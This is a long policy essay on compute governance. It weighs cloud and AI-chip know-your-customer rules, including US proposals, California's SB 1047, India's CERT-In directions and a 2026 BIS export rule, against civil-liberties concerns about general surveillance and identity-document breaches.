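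Commerce planned to define "large" in later technical guidance. Biden's order had set a provisional threshold of 10²⁶ operations, on a cluster able to perform 10²⁰ operations a second. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 took about five times as many operations to train. Very few customers would reach the threshold, but the words "could result" covered training runs that had not yet happened, so a provider would have to ask customers about their plans or infer them from how much computing they ordered.

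Commerce took comments until April 29, 2024, and appears never to have issued a final rule. On January 20, 2025, Trump revoked Biden's AI order, which removed the presidential instruction behind section 7.308 and the standards for foreign resellers. The list of revocations did not include Trump's own 2021 order, which supports the identity program, so Commerce could still revive that program under it. The identity program is the part that would affect the most people.

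### Verification only above a threshold

Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed a much narrower design in October 2023, in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*. Their scheme, borrowed from banking, would apply only above a threshold of computing power, set high enough to cover the development of the most capable models and exclude other developers. Providers would verify customers above that threshold, keep records about them and report high-risk ones to the government.

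Egan and Heim wanted the government to set the threshold with industry and keep adjusting it. If frontier training runs grow fivefold a year, a threshold set at today's frontier will be 25 times too low in two years, and the scheme will cover many ordinary companies without a vote to widen it.

They also argued that governments could control rented computing more precisely than chip sales, since a provider can limit how much a customer gets and suspend access at any time. That appeals to an export official whose alternative is to ban a chip's sale outright. It will alarm anyone who objects to a power to cut off computing, because a provider that can identify its customers also knows whose access to suspend.

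California came close to enacting a version of this in Senate Bill 1047, a broad AI safety bill that the legislature passed in August 2024. The bill included a clause on computing clusters, which it defined as sets of machines with fast connections that can perform at least 10²⁰ operations a second and be used for AI training. Reaching that speed takes about 100,000 H100 chips at their rated speed for 16-bit arithmetic, or about 50,000 at their 8-bit speed.

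The operator of such a cluster would have had duties only when a customer used enough computing power to train a "covered model", which mainly meant one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of over $100 million. The operator would then have had to obtain the customer's identity, payment details, contact details and business purpose, and assess whether the customer meant to train such a model. It would have had to keep the customer's IP addresses and access times, much as under the Commerce proposal. It would also have had to keep records of its compliance for seven years and give them to the state's attorney general on request.

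The California bill's clause treated Americans and foreigners alike, so nobody would have had to prove their nationality. It let operators accept a company's contact details instead of a named employee's, which is a simple way to collect less personal data. But it also required operators to be able to promptly shut down all the resources a customer was using to train or run models. The Commerce proposal's identity program reached more people but had no equivalent shutdown requirement.

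Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. His main objection was that it regulated models based on their size and cost rather than how people would use them, so the veto is little evidence of whether the cluster clause would have worked. The AI law he signed a year later, Senate Bill 53, has no such clause.

Both designs exempt the weekend user, and a provider could apply either threshold from its billing records. But they are easier to evade than a universal check. A customer could split a large job among ten accounts to keep each below the threshold, and a provider that hasn't identified the account holders can't easily tell that the accounts belong to one customer. It could look for accounts that share a payment card or for machines that exchange large amounts of data with each other. A careful evader would use different cards, but it is hard to train one model on machines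 that don't communicate, and this difficulty partly substitutes for identity checks.

### What happened when India adopted a broad rule

India adopted a broad rule on April 28, 2022, when the Indian Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT-In), a government agency, issued binding directions on cybersecurity. The directions ordered companies to report security incidents within six hours and to keep system logs for 180 days. They also required data centers, cloud providers, sellers of virtual private servers and virtual private network (VPN) companies to keep customer records. A VPN encrypts a user's traffic and passes it through the company's own server, so websites receive the server's address instead of the user's.

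These providers must keep each customer's validated name, address and telephone number, the dates of service and the customer's reason for hiring it. They must also record the IP addresses they assign to the customer, the email address, IP address and time at which the customer signed up, and the customer's "ownership pattern". They must keep these records for at least five years after the customer leaves. The directions have no size threshold and don't exempt Indian citizens, so even a blogger renting the cheapest server has to give a reason. CERT-In later clarified that the VPN duties did not apply to private networks that companies run for their own staff.

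CERT-In gave providers until September 25, 2022 to set up the customer checks. Before that deadline, ExpressVPN, Surfshark, NordVPN and Proton VPN all removed their Indian servers, starting with ExpressVPN in June. These companies sell privacy, and many promise to keep no record of what their users do. A file linking each user's name to an assigned address would break that promise. The minister responsible had already said that VPN companies could leave if they didn't like the rules.

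ExpressVPN and Surfshark offered Indian IP addresses through servers in Singapore and Britain, so customers in India could still connect and appear to be in the country, but the records that CERT-In wanted did not exist. Although CERT-In maintained that its directions applied to anyone serving Indian users, wherever the servers were, a record-keeping duty is much harder to enforce against a company with no equipment or staff in India. In January 2025 TechCrunch reported that Apple and Google had removed several VPN apps from their Indian stores after the authorities intervened.

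Server companies had fewer ways to avoid the directions. SnTHostings, a small hosting business in Pune, challenged them in the Delhi High Court in September 2022 with help from the Internet Freedom Foundation, an Indian digital-rights group. The large American cloud companies stayed in India, although industry associations had lobbied for changes.

This is good evidence that a broad identity rule drives away the providers whose customers care most about anonymity, and that the authorities may get fewer records about those customers than they hoped. It is weaker evidence about AI computing, because a VPN company can move a few servers to Singapore in weeks, but the owner of a data center full of AI chips cannot move a building and its power supply that quickly.

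### The export rule now in force

The United States has since used export controls to require data centers, mainly outside its own borders, to investigate their customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the rule on November 16, 2026, and it took effect three days later. It is an "interim final rule", so it applies while BIS is still collecting comments. The comment period ends on January 19, 2027. The rule is meant to stop companies from getting around chip restrictions by renting in third countries, according to BIS's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), whose title uses the administration's new name for AI. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed BIS to issue it.

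Allison and Triolo found that route open in 2024. BIS had advised in 2009 and 2014 that export rules did not cover supplying computing power over a network, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The new rule narrows that position without abandoning it, because the license requirement applies to the chips and not to the rental.

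*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, explains when a supplier needs a license to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips. The supplier needs one if it knows that the chips are going to a data center that will provide more than 12,000,000 "aggregate TPP" of computing power to certain companies. These are companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, a group that includes China and Hong Kong. If a data center buys its chips for a permitted use and later takes on such a customer, the license requirement applies at that point, even to an owner who had no part in the original export.

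Data centers that were already serving these customers have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license or face restrictions on future chip supplies. BIS will decide applications case by case. Since the rule depends on an export or a transfer abroad, it appears not to cover chips that have never left the United States.

### How many chips the threshold allows

TPP adds up across chips, so the threshold is easy to convert. Nvidia's specifications for the faster version of the H100 list 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations a second, but that figure assumes a shortcut that skips some of the zeros in a calculation. The export rules ignore the shortcut, which leaves 1,979 trillion:

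**TPP of one H100 = 1,979 × 8 = 15,832**

**12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 chips**

Nvidia's newer B200 performs 4,500 trillion 8-bit operations a second on the same basis. That gives it a TPP of 36,000, so about 333 of them reach the threshold. It would take 2,500 chips with a TPP of 4,800, the minimum for the most tightly controlled class.

Buying 758 H100s at their release price would cost about $26 million, and renting them would cost between about $800,000 and $3.9 million a month at the prices IntuitionLabs lists. No hobbyist, and hardly any university laboratory, would reach that scale by accident. The threshold is still far below the scale of frontier training, since 758 H100s would need 37 years to supply the chip-hours xAI used for Grok 4. BIS set the threshold low enough to cover companies that run or adapt advanced models as well as those that train the largest ones.

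The limit applies to computing capacity, not the total amount of computing done. Taken literally, a Chinese company that rents 800 H100s for one afternoon exceeds it, while one that rents 700 for three years does not, despite doing far more computing. This is crude, but it helps privacy because a data center can check the size of a rental against the limit without keeping a running total of everything the customer computes.

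Companies can't avoid the threshold simply by spreading chips over several buildings. Morrison Foerster explains that it also applies across "linked data centers", which share resources and balance work as a unified whole, even if the links are purely digital. The firm suggests that operators consider separating the machines that serve Chinese customers from the rest. It also suggests that companies consider commenting to BIS on the threshold and on how capacity is added up.

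### What a data center must find out

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires data centers to carry out "robust due diligence" and to check whether anyone in the listed countries owns or controls a customer, even through other companies. A data center that bills a Singapore company therefore has to trace that company's ownership up to its ultimate parent.

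The provider also has to consider whom the customer is working for, so it may need to ask about the customer's own clients even if it knows who all the customer's shareholders are. 日本時事新聞's *米商務省、先端AIチップの「遠隔利用」を輸出規制に* (2026), a Japanese news report, explains that a customer from an unlisted country is still covered if the data center knows that the customer is training a model for a Chinese company, helping to train one, or supplying one.

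In export law, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, and officials can infer it from a deliberate failure to look. A data center operator therefore can't protect itself by asking no questions, though it isn't expected to catch every deception if it checks properly.

The rule's strongest reason for workload monitoring comes from its exemption for commercial recommender systems, the software that online shops and social networks use to rank products and posts. 日本時事新聞 reports that the exemption comes with a reporting duty and covers only systems designed and used solely to sort, filter or recommend. A system that also generates text, images or software doesn't qualify. To use the exemption, somebody has to establish what a Chinese customer is running on several hundred chips. A signed statement from the customer might be enough, but an operator with doubts would have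 to look at the work itself or at telemetry that hints at it.

The rule is much milder for individuals than the 2024 Commerce proposal. It applies based on where companies are headquartered rather than the citizenship of their staff, and a Chinese student who rents one chip in Frankfurt falls far below the threshold. Providers face the problem of sorting customers only when the customers are large, or when they are small but the provider suspects they are linked.

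BIS includes a due-diligence duty in its summary but leaves data centers to decide what will satisfy an investigator. The duty doesn't come with a list of identity fields, passport checks or access logs like the one in the 2024 proposal. Export law already requires the parties to a controlled transaction to keep their records for five years. A data center that wants to prove it looked into a customer's ownership will have to keep what it found, which in practice means company registers, shareholder lists, contracts and the names of some individual owners.

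BIS itself will receive license applications and certain reports. The most detailed reports concern shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the rule newly requires licenses because of a high risk of diversion. Companies with an American headquarters or parent are exempt if the exporter reports the sales. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) describes these reports as monthly. They contain the names, addresses and telephone numbers of all parties to the transaction and their ultimate parents, along with the destination and TPP of the chips, but they don't identify the customers who rent the chips.

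BIS expects the whole rule to add about 970 reports a year, 440 hours of work and $16,720 in costs, according to 日本時事新聞. That comes to 27 minutes a report, which is very little time to trace the owners of a shell company. The estimate is a net figure, so savings from older paperwork may hide some of the burden. The due diligence will probably also cost data centers money that the estimate doesn't count.

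In the rule, BIS also claims that its earlier restrictions already covered a data center if a Chinese company was its main remote user, with more than half of its computing power. Morrison Foerster calls the agency's claims about earlier deployments "significant but contestable", and they are hard to reconcile with the 2009 and 2014 advice. If BIS is right, operators should have been measuring each Chinese customer's share of their computing power before anyone told them to.

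A different rule, published on January 15 (Federal Register, 2026), sets conditions for licenses to export certain AI chips to China. One condition is that the final recipient must use "rigorous Know Your Customer (KYC) procedures" to keep unauthorized parties from using the chips remotely. A Chinese data center that wants the chips must therefore screen its own customers to American requirements.

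### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress has considered a more direct approach in the Remote Access Security Act, which would amend the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to let BIS control "remote access" to a restricted item as well as its export, re-export or transfer. A foreign person who used a restricted chip over the internet could then need a license even if the chip never moved. The House passed the bill by a wide margin in January 2026, but it appears not to have become law before BIS acted in November under its existing powers.

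The bill would matter most for chips inside the United States. When a Chinese company rents an American server today, nothing is exported, so the November rule gives BIS little authority over the rental. The bill would give BIS that authority but would not itself require identity checks. Any duty to collect names, ownership or access records would come from later regulations, and their breadth would determine whether the result was closer to Egan and Heim's threshold or India's universal register.

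| Measure and status | Whom it covers | What the provider records | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce identity program (proposed January 2024, apparently never final) | Foreign customers and foreign beneficial owners of any size, after a question to everyone | Name, address, payment, contact details, IP addresses and access times | The provider keeps the files; Commerce gets a yearly certification |
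| Section 7.308 of the same proposal | Foreign customers whose transactions could result in training a large model | Identity, size and dates of the run, chips, security practices | Commerce, within 15 days |
| Egan and Heim (proposed 2023) | Customers above an adjustable computing threshold | Verified identity and records of large-scale use | The provider; the government for high-risk customers |
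| California SB 1047 (vetoed September 2024) | Customers of any nationality using enough computing power to train a covered model | Identity, payment, contact details, purpose, IP addresses and access times | The operator; the attorney general can request compliance records |
| CERT-In directions (in force since 2022) | All customers of covered server, cloud and VPN services | Name, address, contact details, purpose, ownership, assigned IP addresses, sign-up details | The provider keeps the files for five years or more; CERT-In can demand them |
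| BIS rule (in force since November 19, 2026) | Companies tied to China, Macau or other arms-embargoed countries that receive over 12,000,000 TPP abroad, after checks on other customers' ownership | Headquarters, ownership and control, whom the customer works for, capacity supplied | The data center keeps its evidence; BIS gets license applications and required reports |
| Remote Access Security Act (passed the House in January 2026) | Foreign users of controlled items, as later rules specify | Nothing until BIS writes rules | Depends on those rules |

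## When monitoring computing becomes general surveillance

Timing a chip's reply and recording every customer's reason for renting a server are both ways of monitoring computing, but hardly anyone would call a ping surveillance of the public. What civil-liberties critics fear is general surveillance, which has five features:

- It covers a whole population, such as everyone who owns a computer or rents a server.
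- It runs continuously, so its records add up to a history.
- Someone can link the records to particular people.
- It covers people whom nobody suspects of anything.
- Officials can use the records for any purpose, including purposes nobody had in mind when collection began.

Many ordinary forms of oversight have some of these features. Someone who applies for a license tells the state about one activity, usually once. A police investigation can be far more intrusive than anything proposed for cloud customers, but it starts with a suspicion about somebody. Inspection can be continuous and require no suspicion. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) point out in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear plant, and that American slaughterhouses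 can't operate without government inspectors on site. This isn't general surveillance, because it covers few people and the inspectors have a narrow job.

Business records come closer to general surveillance. A cloud provider's bills already cover every customer by name, every month. But the provider keeps them for its own reasons, and officials normally have to ask for particular records. A law could turn these records into general surveillance step by step, by requiring the provider to verify customers' names, keep the records longer and hand them over in bulk.

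The five features don't determine whether a scheme is justified. For example, a search of one suspect's house has almost none of them but can still be unjustified.

### The argument from general-purpose computers

Objectors argue that any serious attempt to control dangerous computing must end in general surveillance. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Computers are general-purpose machines, and nobody knows how to build one that runs every program except the dangerous ones.
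2. Nobody can tell a dangerous computation from a harmless one without inspecting it.
3. Effective control therefore requires inspecting all computation.
4. Inspecting all computation is general surveillance.

The starting points are a talk and an essay by Cory Doctorow, a science-fiction writer and digital-rights campaigner. In *The Coming War on General Computation*, a talk at a hackers' congress in Berlin, he described the fight over copying music and films as the start of a much longer conflict over general-purpose computers (Doctorow, 2011). He then turned the talk into an essay, *Lockdown* (Doctorow, 2012).

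He compared computers to wheels. Bank robbers drive away on four wheels, but no legislature would demand a wheel that works for everyone except robbers, because nobody can make one. Cars are different because they still work if a law bans hands-free phones in them. He argued that legislators think of a program as a feature they can remove, like the phone, when the computer is more like the wheel.

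Doctorow argued that the closest thing to a computer that refuses certain programs is a computer with spyware, on which someone else sets rules against the owner's wishes. He cited Sony, which put software on six million music CDs that monitored computers for attempts to read the sound files, blocked those attempts, and hid itself from the computer's owner. He expected other industries to demand similar controls, with better reasons than the record companies had, and admitted that some future programs would frighten even him.

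He was talking about machines that people own and use themselves. When applied to AI, the argument also has to cover data centers, where some of its steps do not hold.

An ordinary computer can run any program given enough time and memory, so a regulator can't remove the ability to train AI models from computers. A chip sold for AI can also forecast the weather. Scher and colleagues find no clear line between AI chips and other chips, so they set their limits by total speed instead. But hardly any computer could finish training a frontier model. One Nvidia H100 would need 28,000 years to supply the computing that went into Grok 4. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a top gaming card from 2022, has a total processing performance of about 5,285, a third of an H100's, so it would need about 84,000 years, even if the model fitted in its memory. Doctorow's comparison of general-purpose computers to wheels is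 therefore a poor fit for a building with 100,000 chips in it.

The objectors have a better case when they claim that nobody can recognize dangerous work from outside. If one customer rents 1,000 chips for a month to train a model that designs medicines, and another rents the same number to train a model that designs toxins, their bills will look the same. In the legal study *Compute Monitoring*, Lu (2025) warns that governments could make providers inspect customers' data to tell a dangerous model from a harmless one of similar size. Lu notes that the Commerce Department's 2024 proposal would have required reports on models with certain capabilities but did not explain who would determine those capabilities, or how.

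Inspectors could learn a little from outside measurements. With the methods of 2025, training needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does, according to Scher and colleagues. An inspector could look for signs of training in network traffic, or require cables too slow for training to be practical. These measures help distinguish training from use, but not work on medicines from work on toxins. Even reading all the code and data might not reveal that difference, because nobody can confidently predict what a new model will be able to do before it is trained. Universal inspection could therefore take away everyone's privacy and still miss the dangerous model.

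Control doesn't always require surveillance. A game console can run only programs that its maker has approved, and the maker doesn't have to observe the player to enforce this. Similarly, an AI chip could be designed to train models only with permission. This would avoid some surveillance, but open-source developers fear having to get approval at least as much as they fear being watched.

Whether inspection amounts to general surveillance depends partly on what the inspector keeps. If software checked every job, reported only "permitted" or "prohibited" and deleted everything else, its records would be of little use for other purposes. But it would still inspect everyone's jobs without any suspicion of wrongdoing, and whoever controlled the software could change what it looked for.

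### Using size instead of content

Supporters of monitoring reply that governments can sort computation by size without looking at its content. Frontier training is rare, expensive and physically easy to spot, so officials could check the few largest users and leave everyone else alone. Heim and Koessler (2024) argue in *Training Compute Thresholds* that the number of operations used in training is currently the most suitable measure for identifying general-purpose models that deserve further scrutiny, though a large number need not mean that a model is dangerous.

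*What Role Can Compute Play in AI Governance*, from the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, recommends excluding small-scale AI computing and all non-AI computing from governance, and contrasts industrial data centers with a PlayStation 5 or a small academic cluster. This limit is a strong reply to the claim that effective control requires inspecting everything. GovAI's *Computing Power and the Governance of AI* also supports using computing power to govern AI in some cases, but calls it a "double-edged sword" that governments could use to infringe on civil liberties.

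Larger data centers are easier to find. Scher and colleagues think a site with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents is hard to hide, and that intelligence services could probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect real difficulty finding a site with fewer than 100. These estimates apply to whole sites. Satellite images can reveal a large data center but can't show that one tenant has rented 500 of its chips, so checking how many chips a customer rents still depends on the provider's records.

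The larger problem is that dangerous work may come to require much less computing. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed to reach a given level of AI capability by a factor of three each year. To keep the same level of protection, the threshold above which inspectors monitor clusters would have to fall just as fast. A limit of 16 H100s would fall to about five after one year, two after two years and 0.6 after three. During the fourth year it would drop below a single RTX 4090, and a rule that began with data centers would apply to home computers.

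Nobody knows whether the trend will continue at that rate. It could also jump, since the transformer design behind today's language models alone accounted for a gain of about 7.2 times. Size is also a poor guide to how people use a finished model, because running one takes far less computing than training it. Scher and colleagues accept that it isn't feasible to stop people using models whose weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, are already public.

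The objectors are right that a size limit may not last. But even if small amounts of computing become dangerous, universal inspection is necessary only if two other things are true. The first is that society can't tolerate even a few failures. Governments don't read every email to catch fraud, because they can tolerate the frauds they miss. The second is that there is no better place to intervene. Someone who designs a virus on a home computer still has to obtain the DNA, and the companies that make DNA can screen their orders. Scher and colleagues answer that some attacks may be infeasible to defend against, and give biological weapons as a possible example.

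### Bostrom's vulnerable world

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom (2019) imagines a world in which all of those conditions hold. He asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Real bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which governments can guard, but nobody could guard all the glass.

His hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless societies greatly strengthen their policing or global governance. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global output lasting more than a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

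Bostrom considers it plausible that more than one person in a million would commit mass destruction whatever the punishment. One in a million of the world's eight billion people is 8,000. If each of them could destroy a city and the police stopped 99 percent, 80 cities would still be destroyed. Under those assumptions, checking a sample of people or waiting for grounds for suspicion would fail.

Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" to show what sufficient policing might look like. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck with cameras and microphones. AI software interprets the live sound and pictures and passes anything suspicious to a human officer, who can question the wearer or send the police. Bostrom estimates that the system could cover the whole world for less than 1 percent of global output if it cost about $140 a person each year. It would blur intimate body parts and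 could hide faces until investigators needed to see them.

The Panopticon would cover a whole population, continuously and without suspicion. Investigators could link its records to named people whenever they needed to. Its purpose is already broad, since Bostrom mentions ordinary law enforcement as an extra benefit. It would also avoid the technical problem that Doctorow described, because the authorities could see everything people typed and everything on their screens without using spyware or breaking encryption. If dangerous computing ever became as easy to obtain as glass, governments might find it simpler to monitor people directly than to track their computers.

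Bostrom doesn't recommend building this system. He later told Cherwell, an Oxford student newspaper, that the paper "doesn't exactly argue for mass surveillance". In the paper he warns that such a system could protect despots from rebellion, let an intolerant majority impose its views on everyone, and make people timid. He gives no overall verdict on whether the protection would be worth these risks. He also considers building the system in advance and leaving it mostly unused, but admits that this would risk "turnkey totalitarianism".

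As a partial safeguard, Bostrom suggests requiring several independent parties to approve the system's operation and showing each official only the information needed for a decision. He leaves open whether this could be achieved in practice. In the meantime, he thinks it might be prudent to begin with narrower measures, such as tracking key biotechnology materials and checking suppliers' customers, which resemble chip tracking and cloud customer verification. A critic could fairly worry that such measures would lead to broader surveillance, since Bostrom also warns that partial measures may give only temporary protection and that more fundamental changes may be the only general solution.

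A frontier training cluster today is more like plutonium than glass, which is why Bostrom's argument doesn't yet support watching all computing.

### Proposals to control the chips themselves

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes that governments treat advanced AI chips as they treat enriched uranium. Sellers of high-end chips would need a license naming the recipient and any intended transfers. Companies with good records could earn exemptions if they reported every resale or relocation to the authorities. Tamper-evident cameras would let officials confirm that the chips were still in their data centers.

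The plan also includes controls inside the chip. A chip could disable itself if it crosses a border without permission, connect only to approved chips, and need explicit authorization to switch between training models and running them. It might also need a new cryptographic signature at regular intervals to keep working.

If a chip needs signatures to keep running, whoever issues them could stop the chip by withholding one, which goes well beyond observation. *Superintelligence Strategy* compares this to remotely deactivating a lost or stolen iPhone, but an iPhone's owner decides when to do that, whereas an authority could turn off a chip even if its owner disagreed.

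To protect privacy, "Superintelligence Strategy" proposes cryptographic methods that would confirm a chip's status without exposing other information. It also suggests that AI inspectors could one day examine code on site and report only whether a project was breaking the rules. The paper mentions the objection that chip controls would concentrate power, but attributes it to people who want no restrictions on AI at all, and dismisses their position as "neither a credible nor a coherent strategy" for national security. This doesn't answer people who accept some controls but ask who could misuse the ability to shut chips off.

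The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns of extinction from advanced AI, goes even further. It aims to prevent artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at all cognitive tasks. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, require its own approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and leave smaller ones alone.

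Any cluster with more computing capacity or memory than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared facility under continuous monitoring. Monitoring could include resident inspectors, cameras, power measurements, devices on the chips and repeat runs of declared work to check that the operator had described it honestly. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the authors expect the limit to have little effect on hobbyists. At a realistic but optimistic speed, a cluster of that size would reach 10²² operations in 7.3 days and 10²⁴ in two years.

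Scher and colleagues address the risk that dangerous AI training will come to need so little computing power that home computers can do it. They doubt that anyone could monitor such machines and say it is "certainly not morally desirable" to try. They propose restricting research into better algorithms and chips instead. Governments might interview researchers, track their employment and place auditors in some organizations. The draft treaty protects home computing by giving up some freedom of research, a trade that many open-source developers would reject.

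The authors also accept that governments could abuse the treaty's powers, but they consider the present course much more dangerous to liberty. They argue that if a company builds a superintelligence that obeys it, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in the world. This may persuade readers who expect superintelligence soon, but those who doubt it will arrive would see no benefit to justify the monitoring. The authors add that the United States already conducts extensive surveillance, including of its own people, but this is unlikely to reassure civil-liberties groups.

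The treaty proposal suggests international control, narrow authority and transparency as safeguards, and would let inspectors see only what they need. But another clause weakens that limit by requiring the treaty's technical body to give the American and Chinese governments all the information it receives or generates, unfiltered, to support verification by their intelligence services.

### Four users

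None of the American measures covers a student with one RTX 4090 at home. The card's TPP is above the 4,800 line, but the June 2026 version of the Chip Security Act exempts gaming hardware. The student would need about 48 such cards to exceed the draft treaty's limit. None of the five features applies today, but that could change if the exemption is removed or dangerous training becomes cheap.

A journalist in Nairobi might rent a small American server to receive documents from sources. The server would have no AI chip and could never train a frontier model. Under the Commerce Department's 2024 proposal, the provider would still have kept a file on the journalist, as it would on every other foreign customer. The file would have included a continuous log of every access, linked to a name and collected without suspicion. The law governing access to the files would have determined whether officials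 could use them for any purpose. Nobody would have inspected the documents, but a record of when and where a reporter worked can itself be revealing.

An open-source team that rents 64 H100s for a week would pay about $16,000 to $75,000. The cluster has about a twelfth of the capacity at which the November 2026 export rule applies to companies tied to China. At the training speed Scher and colleagues assume, the team would use about 4 × 10²² operations. It would pass the draft treaty's monitoring threshold on the second day and finish at 4 percent of the amount the treaty bans. The treaty would require the team to give the coalition access to all its code and data beforehand, use only approved techniques, and get written permission from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Licensing and inspecting a fairly small group falls short of general surveillance, but it would burden a volunteer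 project far more than an identity check would.

A company that rents 10,000 H100s would pay about $11 million to $51 million a month. It could exceed the treaty's limit on training runs in 28 hours and reach 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in President Biden's AI order, in about four months. Few customers rent that many chips, and monitoring one that does is much like stationing inspectors at a nuclear plant.

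| User and measure | Whole population | Continuous | Linked to a person | No suspicion needed | Any purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student, current American measures | No | No | No | Nothing collected | Nothing collected |
| Journalist, 2024 Commerce proposal | All foreign customers, after a question to everyone | Yes | Yes | Yes | Depends on access law |
| Open-source team, draft treaty | No, only larger training runs | During the run | To the team | Yes | Limited on paper, but two governments receive everything |
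| Company, draft treaty | No, unless inspectors can see its users' data | Yes | To the company, and possibly its users | Yes | Limited on paper, but two governments receive everything |

The comparison with a nuclear plant gets more complicated if the company uses the 10,000 chips to run a chatbot, because they may then process private conversations from millions of people. An inspector who measured the building's power would learn nothing about those people, but one who reran a sample of the company's work might have to read what they had typed. Scher and colleagues recognize that the chips may hold sensitive user data and want verification methods that keep it from inspectors. Without such methods, inspecting one large company could expose more people than checking the identity of everyone who rents a small server.

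## The cost of ending anonymous cloud accounts

Identity checks stop people from renting a server without proving who they are. Privacy groups object that the stored identity records attract thieves and that the checks deter people with lawful reasons to stay anonymous. They also argue that the burden falls hardest on people without accepted identity documents, foreigners and small providers. The strength of these objections depends partly on whom a renter wants to stay anonymous from.

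### Anonymous to whom

Most cloud customers are anonymous to the public, because anyone who looks up a website's IP address usually finds the hosting company rather than the customer. The provider knows whatever the customer entered when signing up. The state doesn't know who the customer is until it asks the provider or someone else who can link the account to a person.

A customer who pays with an ordinary card is anonymous to the public but mostly not to the state, because the bank that issued the card has already checked the cardholder's identity and investigators can trace the payment to the bank. The cloud provider has usually checked much less. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), a trade association of mostly small and mid-sized hosting companies, data centers and cloud providers, told the Commerce Department that sign-up systems collect payment and invoicing details at most.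 These systems were not built to check identity documents or compare them with live pictures.

A customer who pays with cryptocurrency, or with a prepaid card bought for cash, may be able to hide from the state too. Voci (2024), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby whose members include global cloud companies, lists prepaid cards among the tools attackers use to avoid being traced. Identity checks therefore remove the most anonymity from the minority who pay in these ways, which includes both hackers and some of the people privacy groups want to protect.

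Much sensitive work requires anonymity only toward the public. A security researcher who connects to a criminal group's servers wants the group to see a rented address instead of one belonging to the researcher's employer. The researcher may even be glad that the hosting company knows whom to call if somebody complains about the traffic. A newspaper usually puts its own name on its drop box for leaked documents, since it is the source who has to stay hidden, and the source doesn't rent the server.

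VPN customers are in a similar position, because checking the VPN company's identity doesn't reveal theirs. That would change if the law treated the VPN as a cloud service, because the company would then have to identify its own users. The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal named proxy services, and the Internet Infrastructure Coalition feared that this would include VPNs, even though a VPN doesn't give its users a machine on which to run their own software.

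Dissidents need anonymity from a state, usually their own. If they pay an American host with a card from a local bank, they have already left a record in the country they fear. An American identity check wouldn't send copies of their passports to that government, but a thief could steal the copies from the provider and sell them to it.

### Stored documents and thieves

The Commerce Department's proposal did not include passport copies among the records that providers would have to keep about foreign customers. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital-rights nonprofit, argued that many providers would keep copies anyway, because they would have to show auditors that they had authenticated customers' documents (CDT, 2024). It expected these to include copies from Americans who had shown a passport only to prove that the rule didn't apply to them.

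The largest recent theft of such documents was from IDScan, a Louisiana company that checks driver's licenses for car-rental firms, cannabis shops and other businesses. On September 1, 2026, the security journalist Krebs (2026) reported that a dark-web site was selling scans of more than 153 million American and Canadian licenses, along with millions of other identity and travel documents. Krebs searched the site for consenting friends and relatives. All nine whose licenses appeared there had been traveling on or very near the date on the scan, and several had rented from Hertz, which IDScan listed as a client.

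IDScan confirmed a break-in three days later, in a notice that instructed search engines not to list it (Smalley, 2026, *IDScan confirms breach after hackers offer 153 million driver's license scans*). In a later filing, the company estimated that the theft affected 13 to 15 million people (Whittaker, 2026, *IDScan confirms hackers stole millions of driver's licenses during data breach*). Both this estimate and the sellers' figure of 153 million scans could be right, but only if each person appeared ten to twelve times on average, which seems high for people who rent cars. IDScan had not seen the full stolen collection and didn't explain its estimate.

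The site had a June 2025 scan of Krebs's own license, but IDScan says the hackers had access only from April 2026. If so, the company had kept an image from a car rental for more than nine months. Otherwise, the hackers had access for much longer than IDScan has admitted. The scan included infrared and ultraviolet images, which document readers use to detect forgeries. A theft like this makes later identity checks less reliable, because a criminal could use the stolen file as a template for a fake license that passes an automated check.

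Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, resembles a cloud provider more closely because it verifies customers who hold continuing accounts. The Record's *Nearly 70,000 impacted by Coinbase breach involving $20 million ransom demand* reports that criminals bribed overseas support agents to copy customer data in a breach that began in December 2024 and affected 69,461 people. The agents copied bank account numbers, balances, transaction histories, and photos of passports and other identity documents. Coinbase refused to pay the ransom in May 2025 and expected to spend $180 million to $400 million on the response, or roughly $2,600 to $5,800 for each person affected.

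In October 2025 the chat service Discord disclosed that hackers had accessed ID photos from about 70,000 users. Discord's *Update on a Security Incident Involving Third-Party Customer Service* (2025) explains that an outside contractor had used the photos to review users' appeals about their age. The hackers claimed to have more than two million photos, according to SecurityWeek's *Discord Says 70,000 Users Had IDs Exposed in Recent Data Breach*.

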